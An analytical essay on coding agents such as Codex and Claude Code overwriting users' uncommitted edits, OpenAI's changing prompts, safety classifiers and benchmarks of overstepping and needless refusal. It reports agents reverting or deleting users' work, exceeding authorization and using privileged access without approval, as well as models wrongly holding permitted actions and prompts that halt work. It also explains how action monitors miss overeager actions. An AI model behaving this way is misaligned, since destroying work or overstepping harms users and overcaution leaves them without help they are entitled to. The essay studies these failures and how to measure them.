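The losses can be serious. In a forum post titled *Codex will overwrite any code changes it did not create*, a user complains that if they change files while Codex is working, Codex restores those files to the previous commit as "clean up". In another post, *Codex overwrote months of my local project work*, a user reports that Codex replaced their local code with an old version from the repository. They had no backup and recovered nothing after searching Git's records, the editor's history and the disk.

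Each of these accounts comes from one person and is unconfirmed, but OpenAI noticed a similar tendency. Its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), a safety report published with the model, notes that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they found edits the user had made during the task.

### How OpenAI narrowed its instructions

OpenAI's prompt for Codex covers this case, and later versions are less restrictive. In the late 2025 prompts for GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI warned the model that the folder might already contain uncommitted changes, and told it never to revert changes it had not made unless the user explicitly asked. The model was supposed to carefully read and work with changes in files it had recently touched, and ignore changes in unrelated files.

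A separate instruction in the same prompts required the model to "STOP IMMEDIATELY" and ask the user how to proceed if it noticed unexpected changes that it had not made. (The instruction appears in the prompt text around an OpenAI code change titled *feat: clarify that gpt-5-codex should not amend commits unless requested*.) So the agent would ignore a comment that the user added to an unrelated file before the agent started, but if the user added the same comment ten minutes later and the agent noticed, it would stop work until the user replied.

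Under a later version, the model had to stop and ask only if the changes directly conflicted with its task. Under an even later one, it had to work with the changes and ask only if they had made the task impossible.

OpenAI's system cards show the same trend. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) describes extra prompting to make the model clarify conflicting edits with the user before going on. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) explains that OpenAI trained the new models to avoid overwriting users' work "without relying on extra cautious prompting". For GPT-6.2, OpenAI advises developers to let the model make reasonable, reversible assumptions and state them. If developers add a suitable tool, the model can also ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer.

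Some OpenAI prompts still contain the old wording, because OpenAI keeps separate prompts for different models. Tech Dev Notes has a copy of the GPT-5-Codex prompt, listed for an alpha release of Codex (0.148.0), that includes the order to stop. Other companies' agents may contain it too, since OpenAI has recommended its standard Codex-Max prompt as a starting point for developers who build their own agents.

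The ban on reverting survived every revision. What OpenAI kept changing was when the agent had to stop.

### Two edits and a failing test

The invoice bug shows how the versions differ. A company sends a customer in Tokyo an invoice early on 1 October 2026, when it is still 30 September on the company's server. The old code counts the 30-day payment term from the server's date and gives Friday 30 October. The correct date is Saturday 31 October, and a test in the project checks for it.

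While the agent is fixing the time zone, the user adds two lines that move weekend due dates to the following Monday. The function now looks like this:

```
def due_date(invoice, tz):                            # agent
    sent = invoice.sent_at.astimezone(tz).date()      # agent
    day = sent + timedelta(days=30)                   # agent
    if day.weekday() >= 5:                            # user
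        day += timedelta(days=7 - day.weekday())      # user
    return day
```

With both edits in place, the function returns Monday 2 November and the test fails. Deleting the user's two lines would make the test pass. Running `git restore invoice.py` would be worse, because it would discard both edits and bring back the bug. Every version of the prompt forbids both actions, but the versions differ on what the agent should do instead.

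| Instruction | When the agent notices the user's lines | When the test fails |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on any unexpected change | Stops and asks | Has not got this far |
| Stop only on a direct conflict | Continues, since a weekend rule is compatible with a time-zone fix | Probably asks, if it considers the failing test a direct conflict |
| Ask only if the task has become impossible | Continues | Keeps both edits and reports why the test fails |

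Under the first instruction, the agent stops too early to ask anything useful. It can only tell the user that somebody has changed invoice.py, which the user already knows. If it had continued until the test failed, it could have asked whether invoices can be due on a Saturday.

The agent can also check its own fix without changing the user's lines. It copies the project to a temporary folder, removes the weekend rule from the copy and runs the test there. The test passes, so the time zone is now right and the weekend rule caused the failure. The agent should probably not change the date in the test to 2 November without asking, because the user may still be working on the rule or deciding whether to keep it.

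### Why the duty to stop over-protected

The agent had to stop when a change surprised it, but surprise is a poor guide to whether anything is at risk. Formatters and build tools also rewrite files, sometimes because the agent has just run them. An agent that has condensed its memory of a long session may be surprised by its own edits. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max may have been especially prone to this, because it was OpenAI's first model trained to keep working after condensing its memory several times.

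Mistakes about who made a change also do less harm under the ban than under the duty to stop. The reason given for the ban in the late-2025 prompts was that the user had made the changes, which isn't always true. If a formatter made them, an agent following the ban merely leaves some tidy code alone, but an agent that stops may waste the user's afternoon if they have gone out and left it to work.

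At the same time, OpenAI was trying to keep the model from stopping before the work was finished. In its prompting guide, it tells developers to remove instructions that ask the model for upfront plans or status updates, because these can make it stop early.

A control experiment in *SWE-Touch* provides the best evidence that stopping was unnecessary. While seven models were working, the experiment inserted small edits that were compatible with the task but did not complete it. On average, the models solved 75.1% of tasks without the edits and 75.0% with them. They could handle harmless changes without stopping, so asking about each one would have gained nothing.

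Stopping did protect against one danger. An agent may read invoice.py, spend several minutes working out a fix, and then write the whole file back from the version it read earlier. If the user has saved an edit in the meantime, the agent overwrites it without meaning to. Database programmers call this a lost update.

The editing tool can prevent accidental overwrites with less effort than a duty to stop. It can record a fingerprint of the file when the agent reads it and block the write if the fingerprint has changed. The agent then rereads the file and edits the current version. Replacing only specific lines also helps, since the rest of the file stays as the user left it. For the ban to work, it has to cover accidental overwrites as well as deliberate reverts.

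### Training models to leave users' edits alone

OpenAI also changed its training for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, using reinforcement learning in which a second model played the user and made conflicting edits while the agent worked. The agent earned a reward if it finished the attempt without reverting those edits.

OpenAI then built a test of whether models preserve users' changes and avoid destructive actions. By the time of the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), it had added a harder test, in which the agent must undo its own changes after a long session while keeping simulated user work. The table combines scores from several system cards, up to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). A perfect score is 1.

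| Model | Avoided destructive actions | Undid its own changes perfectly | Preserved the user's work while undoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | | |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | | |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | | |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

The scores in the first column improved steadily and then levelled off. Some of the jump between GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex may come from the extra prompting OpenAI introduced with the newer model, so the scores don't show how much of the improvement came from training.

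The most surprising row is GPT-5.3-Codex, which did well on the general test but almost completely failed the undoing test. A model can evidently learn to leave the user's lines alone while adding code and still destroy them when asked to undo its work, probably because the easiest way to undo an edit is to restore the whole file, which removes everybody's changes. GPT-5.5 did much better but still fell well short of a perfect score.

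To undo only its own work, an agent needs a record of its edits as well as a list of the files it created. The program that runs the agent could save each edit as a patch and, when the user asks for an undo, reverse the patches with `git apply -R`, starting with the newest. Git rejects a patch if the lines around it no longer match. That would happen in the invoice example, because the user's lines are directly below the agent's. The agent would then have to restore the old date calculation by hand and leave the weekend rule in place. This takes more work than restoring the whole file, but the rejected patch at least alerts the agent to somebody else's code nearby.

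In July 2026, OpenAI reported a stricter score alongside the usual one. An agent can avoid overwriting anything by doing nothing, so the stricter score also requires it to complete the task correctly.

| Model | Avoided overwriting | Avoided overwriting and completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

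If both scores come from the same runs, GPT-5.6 Sol left the user's work intact but failed the task in 39% of runs, and GPT-5.5 did so in 44%. The tasks were meant to be challenging, so many of these failures may be unrelated to the user's edits. Still, the first score alone can make a model look better than it is.

Sol overwrote users' work slightly more often than GPT-5.5 but completed just as many tasks safely. OpenAI had dropped the cautious prompting to let the model work more independently, and the change made no overall difference on this test. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended in coding tasks, though it rarely did.

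OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results for a newer model in simulated workplace applications such as email and project management. Without instructions about when to ask for confirmation, GPT-5.6 Sol took destructive actions in 2.9% of the relevant cases and Astra in none. With the instructions, neither model did. These results are encouraging, but deleting the wrong item in an application is a different mistake from overwriting two lines in a shared file. In a simulation of OpenAI's own coding work, Astra received about 53% fewer serious misalignment flags than Sol, though it still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval.

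### When the user's edit breaks the task

The weekend rule was a sensible edit that clashed with an old test. A user's edit can also prevent the agent from doing what the user asked. The main experiment in *SWE-Touch* tests this with deliberately unhelpful edits to 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

To find out where to put the edits, three models first attempted each task, and a program identified lines that they had all changed or, failing that, all read. A separate agent then wrote a small, plausible change near those lines, seven lines long on average. Each change had to pass three checks:

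1. The task's tests fail with the user's edit alone.
2. The tests pass with the reference fix alone.
3. The tests fail with both.

The third check ensures that an agent cannot just add the standard fix and ignore the user's code. In the experiment, the edit arrived when the agent opened or changed the relevant code, along with a message that appeared to come from the user. If the agent removed the edit and returned to the same code, the edit could reappear, up to a total of three deliveries.

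All nine models solved fewer tasks with the edits than without them, by an average of 7.7 percentage points. The table shows how much the effect varied.

| Model | Solved alone | Solved with conflicting edits | Average tokens alone | Average tokens with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 83.3% | 367,000 | 506,000 |
| GPT 5.5 | 80.5% | 79.2% | 1,344,000 | 1,141,000 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5% | 62.7% | 865,000 | 904,000 |
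| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.8% | 63.8% | 827,000 | 954,000 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 57.2% | 40.7% | 763,000 | 806,000 |

Tokens are the chunks of text a model reads and writes, and users usually pay for them. Seven of the nine models used more tokens with the edits, but the extra tokens did not reliably help. Claude Opus 4.8 used 38% more and lost little, DeepSeek V4 Pro used 15% more and lost 11 points, and GPT 5.5 used fewer and had the smallest loss.

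The researchers then examined runs that had failed on tasks the same model could solve alone. In 63.3% of them, the user's conflicting code was still active at the end. In another 13.9%, the agent had replaced the code with something wrong, and in 11.6% it had only partly reconciled the two. Claude Opus 4.8 left the conflict in place in only 17.2% of its failures but wrote a wrong replacement in 37.9%, whereas MiniMax M2.7 mostly left the user's code alone.

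In a smaller comparison of four models, silent edits reduced success by 1.0 to 9.5 points. Adding a message from the user about the edit helped only one model, GLM 5.1. The other three did slightly worse than with silent edits, although differences of a point or so could easily be chance.

Results on longer tasks were mixed. On 25 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, the success rates of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 did not fall. On 25 tasks from DeepSWE, another benchmark of long tasks, they fell by 10 and 8 points, respectively. With two runs per task, a 10-point drop means five more failures in 50 runs.

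These results seem to count against the ban on reverting. Models that more often challenged the user's code tended to lose less, and an agent that always preserved it would have failed many of the tasks. But the benchmark scores an agent only on whether the tests pass, so stopping to ask earns no credit. The scoring also depends on the original request still standing. A real user who put the same lines back twice after the agent removed them would presumably want them there.

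The request and the later edit are conflicting evidence about what the user wants. The edit is more recent, but it may be a mistake or unfinished. Knowing who wrote the lines isn't enough for the agent to decide which to follow. The latest Codex instruction seems about right here, because the edit may have made the task impossible and the user can resolve the contradiction in a sentence.

If nobody answers, the agent can finish its version on a separate branch and leave the user's file as it is, so the user can choose between the two versions. This follows OpenAI's advice to make reversible assumptions, whereas deleting uncommitted lines can't be undone.

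### Several agents in one folder

Some programmers run several agents at once in the same working copy of a repository. Each agent then constantly finds unexpected changes, and under the late-2025 prompts they could all end up waiting for the user. Agents can also mistake one another's edits for their own failed attempts.

Peter Steinberger, a programmer who often works this way, has published Git rules for his agents. They must not run destructive commands such as `git reset --hard` without explicit written permission, and they must not revert or delete other agents' work without agreement. An agent must not delete a file to silence a type error, because another agent may be editing that file. Each agent should commit only the files it has touched, and list every path.

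Listing paths prevents the common accident of committing everything, including other agents' unfinished work, but it doesn't separate changes within a file. If the agent runs `git commit -m "Fix time zone" -- invoice.py`, Git stores the whole file, including the user's weekend rule. The user's lines aren't lost, but the commit message labels them as part of a time-zone fix, and the agent may push them to the server before the user has finished.

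Some commands with harmless-sounding names also remove other people's changes. `git stash` sets aside uncommitted changes to tracked files and returns those files to the last commit. An agent might use it to check whether a test was already failing. While the changes are stashed, every other agent working in the folder will find its edits missing and may start redoing them.

Separate worktrees avoid most of this. A worktree is an additional working folder attached to the same repository, with its own branch and its own copy of the tracked files. *Error Recovery and Rollback Patterns for Codex CLI* (2026) recommends one for parallel agents, or for a user who wants to keep working while Codex runs. For the invoice fix, the commands might be:

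```
git worktree add -b agent/due-date ../invoices-agent
cd ../invoices-agent                 # the agent works and commits here
cd ../invoices                       # the user's own folder
git diff main...agent/due-date       # the user reviews the agent's commits
git worktree remove ../invoices-agent
```

The agent can now edit, restore or reset files in its own folder without touching the user's uncommitted lines. It also no longer has to decide who made which change, since nobody else should be working there.

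The isolation isn't complete. All worktrees of a repository share one list of stashes, so `git stash pop` in one folder can bring back changes that an agent stashed in another. The worktrees also use the same database and other outside services unless somebody sets up separate ones. A new worktree starts from a commit, so it lacks the user's uncommitted edits and any files Git ignores, such as rates.csv. If the fix depends on either, the agent will test it against the wrong version of the project.

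Worktrees also keep the two edits separate until somebody merges them. Suppose the user commits the weekend rule and then merges the agent's branch. The two edits are on neighbouring lines, so Git reports a conflict and the user has to combine them. If a few unchanged lines had separated the edits, Git would have merged them without reporting a conflict. The test would still fail, and somebody would still have to decide whether an invoice can be due on a Saturday.

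## Measuring errors in both directions

A stricter protective rule usually prevents more unwanted changes but also blocks more of the changes users want. To compare two versions of a rule, a team has to count both the unwanted changes each version allows and the wanted changes it blocks on the same tasks.

### Four numbers

Suppose a team tries a rule on 50 coding tasks. The agent attempts 1,000 changes, and the users later decide that they wanted 980 of them but not the other 20.

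| Measure | Count | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted changes blocked | 49 of 980 | 5% |
| Unwanted changes let through | 4 of 20 | 20% |
| Interruptions | 30 questions in 50 tasks | 0.6 per task |
| Tasks left unfinished | 6 of 50 | 12% |

The last two rows matter because a block can have almost no effect on a task or make it fail, depending on whether the agent finds another way. An agent that asks before every edit might block nothing and finish every task, but still interrupt its user constantly. Agents also fail for reasons unrelated to the rule, so the team should compare the last row with results from the same tasks run without the rule.

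A single accuracy score would be misleading. This rule made the right decision on 947 of the 1,000 changes (94.7%), but having no rule would have scored 98%, because nearly all the changes were wanted.

### Anthropic's classifier

Anthropic has published both error rates for the classifier that reviews Claude Code's riskier actions. The engineers measured needless blocks on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees and misses on the 52 overeager actions mentioned earlier.

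| | Benign actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% (about 850) | 6.6% (3 or 4 of 52) |
| Both stages | 0.4% (about 40) | 17% (about 9 of 52) |

The first stage gives an immediate yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it blocks an action, the second stage reads the same material and reasons before deciding. The second stage can only overturn blocks, so it removes needless ones but also adds misses.

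Whether that is a good trade depends on how rare unwanted actions are. Let p be the share of actions that are unwanted, f the share of benign actions the classifier blocks, and m the share of unwanted actions it misses. In N actions, it then makes

N(1 − p)f needless blocks and Npm misses.

The table applies this to 10,000 actions.

| Unwanted actions | Needless blocks, first stage | Needless blocks, both stages | Misses, first stage | Misses, both stages | Share of blocks justified, both stages |
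|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 842 | 40 | 6.6 | 17 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 849 | 40 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 850 | 40 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2% |

If one action in 1,000 is unwanted, the second stage prevents about 780 needless blocks for each extra miss. That tradeoff is worthwhile when a miss means an unwanted changelog entry, but probably not when it means a deleted production database. A team could therefore use only the first stage for the few irreversible operations and both stages for everything else.

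The miss rate is much less certain than the rate of needless blocks. With 9 misses in 52 actions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 52 actions come from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed. The classifier in this test ran on Sonnet 4.6, and a newer model may do better. Auto mode is now the default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), so the classifier's errors matter more.

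Anthropic also tried giving the classifier different information. A version that saw only the agent's commands, without the user's messages, missed the fewest overeager actions, so it would have looked best if Anthropic had measured only misses. Anthropic rejected it because it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

A small error rate per action can still be noticeable over a whole task. If needless blocks occur independently at 0.4%, a task with 100 reviewed actions has a 33% chance of at least one. Most needless blocks lead to a single retry, because Claude Code passes the reason for the block back to the agent, which usually finds another way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and alerts the user. If it is running without a user, it ends the session, so a series of needless blocks leaves the task unfinished.

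### What an approval rate shows

Anthropic concedes that a user who reviews every action carefully might do better than the classifier, but few people keep that up. According to Anthropic's article on the classifier, users accept 93% of the prompts in Claude Code's manual mode. Anthropic calls the problem approval fatigue, meaning that people pay less attention to each request as the requests pile up.

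The approval rate doesn't prove that users are fatigued. If only one request in 1,000 is unwanted, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9% of requests. To measure fatigue, somebody would have to insert requests that the user is known not to want, and compare how many the user approves early and late in the day.

How people configure their agents is better evidence that frequent prompts backfire. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff had told Codex to allow every command that begins with `python`, which can run almost any program. One person's settings always allowed a command that starts another Codex with its safeguards off. Other users switch to a mode with no restrictions.

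A rule that over-protects can end up protecting too little, because people disable it. Error rates measured while the rule is on won't reflect this, so a team should also record how often users turn it off or add broad exceptions.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex normally works inside a sandbox, which lets it read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands there, but not use the network. When an action needs more than that, Auto-review has a second agent decide instead of the user. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI:

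- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, so nobody reviewed them.
- Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7.
- After 4 of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue. After the other 3, it stopped and asked the user.

In manual mode, all 720 would have interrupted somebody, so interruptions fell by a factor of 240 in this sample. OpenAI reports a general reduction by a factor of roughly 200. In separate tests, Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests it reviewed from real sessions and caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions.

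The reported miss rates for overeager actions, 9.7% for OpenAI's Auto-review and 17% for Anthropic's Claude Code classifier, are not directly comparable because they come from different kinds of test. OpenAI's cases were synthetic, while Anthropic's came from real sessions and may have been harder to recognise. The two systems also review different actions. If an agent deletes the untracked rates.csv inside its own folder, Anthropic's classifier reviews the shell command, but Auto-review does not because nothing has left the sandbox.

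The figures for blocking also differ, because seven denials are 1% of the reviewed actions but 0.07% of all actions. Some or all of those denials may have been right, so they are not a count of mistakes.

A fair comparison would run both systems on the same tasks and check what had changed at the end. Wu and colleagues left Auto-review out of their tests because most of the harms they planted would never have reached it. They tested Claude Code's auto mode, with a GPT model as the classifier, on 682 tasks. Harm occurred in 14.8% of runs, compared with 19.7% for an agent without an approval step. But the share of tasks completed without harm was also lower, at 44.0% compared with 57.4%. Reporting only the harm rates would have hidden this drop. The agent without approvals ran in different software, which may explain part of both differences.

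### OverEager-Gen

OverEager-Gen, the benchmark by Qu and colleagues, measures how often agents overstep when no classifier or user is there to stop them. Each scenario consists of an ordinary request, a small set of files, conditions for success, and traps, such as deleting the only copy of some credentials. The researchers log the agent's shell commands and file edits, and compare the files before and after. A program, rather than a language model, then checks whether the agent triggered any trap.

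A scenario is useful only if cautious and careless agents get different results. The researchers therefore describe three scripted agents for each scenario and require the careless script to trigger more traps than the cautious one. In one folder clean-up, the cautious script deletes temporary files and triggers no traps. The moderate script also deletes an old database migration, and the careless one deletes two whole folders.

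The benchmark has 500 scenarios, with about 7,500 runs across 15 combinations of agent and model. In the 76 paired scenarios, removing the consent text raised Claude Code's rate of overstepping from 0.0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6. With MiniMax M2.7, the rate rose from 3.9% to 21.1%, but a repeat of the version without the consent text gave 6.6%, which is another reason to doubt the size of the effect.

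In the larger set, the choice of agent software made more difference than the choice of model.

| Agent | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

Qu and colleagues attribute the low rates of OpenHands, an open-source agent, to its asking before it continues, and call the other three agents permissive. But they had switched off confirmation prompts in all the runs, so something else must explain part of the difference, perhaps the instructions OpenHands gives the model. Because of this setting, the rates for Claude Code also describe it only without auto mode.

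The automatic check is slightly too strict. Two people reviewed 50 runs, including 25 that the check had flagged, and judged 6 of the flagged runs acceptable. All six involved race conditions, which are bugs that depend on the timing of events. The reviewers found no overstepping that the check had missed.

### SNARE

*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a second benchmark, found nearly the opposite for OpenHands. It ran four agents with five models each, 500 times per combination. Agents overstepped in 19.51% of the 10,000 runs, and OpenHands had the highest average rate, at 36%. With Sonnet 4.6, OpenHands overstepped in 42.8% of runs, compared with 1.1% in OverEager-Gen, while Claude Code overstepped in 19.6%, compared with 27.7%.

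Several differences between the benchmarks could explain this. SNARE concentrates on scenarios likely to make the agent overstep. After giving every kind of scenario a minimum number of runs, it uses the remaining runs on the kinds with the highest estimated rates of overstepping so far. It also adds small pressures to the prompt or files. The researchers therefore describe 19.51% as the rate at which they could provoke overstepping, not the rate in normal use.

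SNARE also counts an agent as overeager if any file has been added to or is missing from the folder at the end of a run, even if the user would have been happy with the change. It would flag an agent that fixed the invoice bug and added a useful test, but would miss an edit that ruined an existing file unless the scenario had a trap for it. This is almost the reverse of the narrowed rule, which lets agents create new files and protects existing ones. The rate of overstepping did not rise as SNARE learned which scenarios to favour, so the file check probably explains more of the high rates than this steering does.

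Both papers find that agent software matters more than the model. Given the reversal, neither is good evidence about which software is safest.

### What these benchmarks leave out

An agent that refused every request would get a perfect 0% for overstepping on both benchmarks. An agent that followed the rule literally would do almost as well, since the rule forbids nearly everything the traps are designed to catch.

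OverEager-Gen reports task completion, and OpenHands had both the least overstepping and the most completed tasks. This suggests that an agent can be cautious without completing fewer tasks. But OverEager-Gen reports the two rates separately. Claude Code completed 69.9% of tasks and overstepped in about 17% of runs, averaged over the three models in the table. If both figures cover the same runs, the share that completed the task without overstepping could be anywhere from 52% to 70%. SNARE also records completion as a separate verdict, but its main results don't include completion rates.

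A low completion rate wouldn't show how often an agent refused needlessly, because agents can also fail tasks by running out of time or writing bad patches. Neither benchmark counts unnecessary questions as errors.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces *AuthorizationBench*, which also scores completion and overstepping separately. It is built from 44 real cases in which agents exceeded their instructions. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate was 14.0% when the agent consulted the user before finishing the task and 21.6% when it did not. Asking may well have helped, since the simulated user always refused proposals that went too far, but more careful models may also ask more often. The benchmark does not measure how many of the questions a real user would have found pointless, so it cannot show whether the improvement justified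 the interruptions.

*SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) counts needless refusals directly. It describes 106 actions an agent is about to take at work, with the available evidence, and asks a model whether to proceed or hold. The right answer is to proceed in 56 cases and hold in 50, so a model that always holds scores only 47.2%. Across 30 combinations of model and settings, the models wrongly held 28.1% of the actions they should have allowed and wrongly allowed 1.0% of those they should have held.

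The models correctly judged 98.5% of the cases based on famous scandals, but only 63.8% of the harmless cases that resembled them. In one harmless case, all 30 combinations held a credit-limit increase even though its fairness checks were complete and signed, presumably because it resembled the Apple Card controversy. With labels from three independent raters, wrongful holds rose to 41.1%, but the extra difficulty of the scandal lookalikes mostly disappeared.

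### Judging an action and taking it

Models look far too cautious in *SteerBench-Work* but reckless in *OverEager-Gen*. This may be partly because models in the first benchmark only judge a described action, whereas agents in the second have to complete a task.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on the same 48 scenarios in two ways, by having them judge a proposed action and by having them do the task. All ten asked the user less often when doing the task. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5% of its judgements but only 4.2% of its attempts at the task. The cause isn't clear, because the two set-ups differ in several respects, including whether the model sees the proposed action. But a team that tests a rule by describing actions to a model will probably overestimate how often the agent will stop to ask.

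The study also shows how hard it can be to establish what users want. In 12 of its pairs, the same action follows a request for it in one version and a narrower request in the other. For example, the agent moves a meeting after the user asks it to, or after the user asks only for a list of conflicts. Models almost always stopped when the request was narrower, but a majority of the three human annotators would have let the agent act in 8 of those 12 cases. The annotators were all computer science students, and a different group might be stricter. If they are typical, some of what benchmarks count as overstepping is help that people would accept.

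Written rules remove most of this uncertainty. When an explicit policy determined the right answer, three of the models scored between 97.3% and 100%. Together they made six errors, all of them unnecessary questions. The cases were short and artificial, but the results suggest that models follow a clear rule more reliably than they guess an unstated one.

### Do prohibitions make agents worse at their work?

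A rule that never blocks anything the user wants could still do harm by distracting the agent. In *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the files of standing instructions that programmers write for their agents. They ran Claude Code with Opus 4.6 on bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified and measured whether the project's tests passed.

In one experiment, researchers started with 18 rules and removed them one at a time, using 35 tasks that the agent solved only some of the time. The three rules that seemed to help were all prohibitions.

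| Rule | Drop in tasks solved when removed |
|---|---|
| Do not refactor unrelated code or add unnecessary features | 20.0 points |
| Do not install new dependencies unless absolutely necessary | 8.6 points |
| Do not modify files unrelated to the issue | 5.7 points |

With 35 tasks, 5.7 points is a difference of two tasks, which could easily be chance. Only the first result was statistically significant, and it would not remain so after a strict correction for testing 18 rules. Two other prohibitions, against unrequested documentation or formatting changes and against changing the build or test configuration, made no clear difference. The four rules that seemed to hurt all required the agent to do something, such as handling edge cases.

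Prohibitions can be harmful. When the researchers gave the agent only the rule about dependencies, it failed 4 of 17 tasks that it had previously solved. It also failed about 2 of the 17 on a rerun with no rules, so the rule may have caused two of the failures or none. In another experiment, rule files picked at random raised the share of tasks solved from 50.0% to 63.8%, as much as carefully chosen ones did, which suggests that the content of a rule matters less than expected.

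The study provides modest evidence that a ban on unrelated changes won't make the agent worse at fixing bugs. It doesn't show that such a ban prevents unwanted changes, because the researchers didn't count them. It also provides little evidence about the literal rule, because the three helpful prohibitions all allow the changes the task needs and none depends on who created the file.

### A paired test set

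A good test of a protective rule includes changes that look alike but differ in whether the user wants them. Wu and colleagues did this for commands that hide harmful behaviour. Each of their 102 dangerous tasks has a "safe twin" with the same request, files and command, but the program that the command runs is harmless. One safety model blocked the command in 8.8% of the dangerous tasks and 8.8% of the twins, so it did not distinguish harmful programs from harmless ones.

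Pairs also show whether a rule that scores well is responding to the relevant facts. Pochampally's crude rule, which looks for risky words, agreed with the human annotators on 69.1% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models. But when one important fact changed, such as whether a deletion was permanent, the rule changed its answer in only 9 of 48 pairs (19%), while the models did so in 46% to 71% of pairs.

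For a coding agent, each pair could consist of one needed and one unneeded change to the same kind of object:

| Object | Needed change | Unneeded change |
|---|---|---|
| An existing test | The fix adds an argument, so the agent updates the test's call | The fix is wrong, and the agent changes the expected date to match it |
| A branch on the server | The user says "delete old-login" | The user says "clean up old branches", and old-login holds a colleague's unfinished work |
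| The lock file | The fix needs a newer time-zone library | The fix needs no new library, but the agent upgrades them all |
| A running job | The agent cancels a test job it started | The agent cancels a colleague's job with a similar name |
| rates.csv | The user asks for this month's exchange rates | The user asks for a rounding fix, and altering a rate makes the test pass |

The command that deletes old-login is identical in both halves of the second pair, so a rule that reads only the command must get one of them wrong. A pair counts as correct only if the rule allows the needed change and stops the unneeded one. Simple policies then get the scores they deserve:

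| Policy | Needed changes blocked | Unneeded changes let through | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Forbid everything | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Toss a coin each time | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Literal rule | 80% | 0% | 20% |

The literal rule gets only the running job right, because that is the one needed change to something the agent made.

The agent should carry out these tasks in a real working folder, not just judge descriptions of them. Before counting unfinished tasks, the team should also check that the rule allows each one to be completed. *Permission Denied* (2026), which tests coding agents under strict security policies, calls a task "blocked by design" if the policy forbids something the task requires. No agent could finish such a task, so the rule causes the failure. The invoice fix would be blocked by design under the literal rule.

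If the agent asks before making a change, a script can answer as the user would, approving the needed change and rejecting the unneeded one. The team should then repeat the test with a script that approves every change. Any extra damage in the second run shows how much the rule relies on users reading the prompts.

Five pairs would be enough to catch an obviously bad rule, but not to show that a rule is safe. Even if a rule stopped all 52 unneeded changes in a test, its true miss rate could still be almost 6%. To be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1%, a team would need to test the rule on about 300 unneeded changes without a miss.

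Half the changes in a paired set are unneeded, far more than in ordinary work. To predict what users will experience, the team needs to put the two measured error rates into the earlier formula, with a value of p from its own logs. For example, a rule that blocks 5% of needed changes and lets through 5% of unneeded ones makes both errors equally often in the test. But if only one change in 1,000 is unneeded in ordinary work, the rule will block about 1,000 needed changes for every unneeded one it lets through.

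## What authorship still adds once the rule is narrowed

Once a team has worked out a good footprint for each task and restricted the operations that are hard to undo, a critic could argue that it no longer matters who created anything. The agent may edit a colleague's file if the request covers the change, as in the invoice fix, and should otherwise leave the file alone, whoever wrote it. An untracked file is equally hard to recover whether a person, a formatter or a language model wrote it.

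The critic can add that establishing authorship takes a lot of work. Agents are often wrong about what they made, so somebody has to build a log, with special treatment for copies, subagents and scripts. On this view, "do not modify what you did not create" was only a rough substitute for asking what the task covers and what can be undone, and a team that can answer those two questions should stop using the rule.

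### Eight cases

To test the objection, compare two policies that differ only in whether they take account of authorship. Under the policy that ignores it:

- If the request covers a change that is easy to undo, the agent goes ahead.
- If the request covers a change that is hard to undo, the agent asks first, unless the user has already named both the operation and its object.
- If the request doesn't cover the change, the agent leaves things as they are.

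The other policy is the same, except that the agent may freely change anything it created in the current session. For this test, the request also covers new things the user asked the agent to make. Verdicts that differ between the two policies are in bold.

| Covered by the request | Easy to undo | Made by the agent | Example | Ignoring authorship | Counting authorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
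| Yes | Yes | Yes | Reword a new test that the user asked for | Allow | Allow |
| Yes | Yes | No | Correct the due-date function | Allow | Allow |
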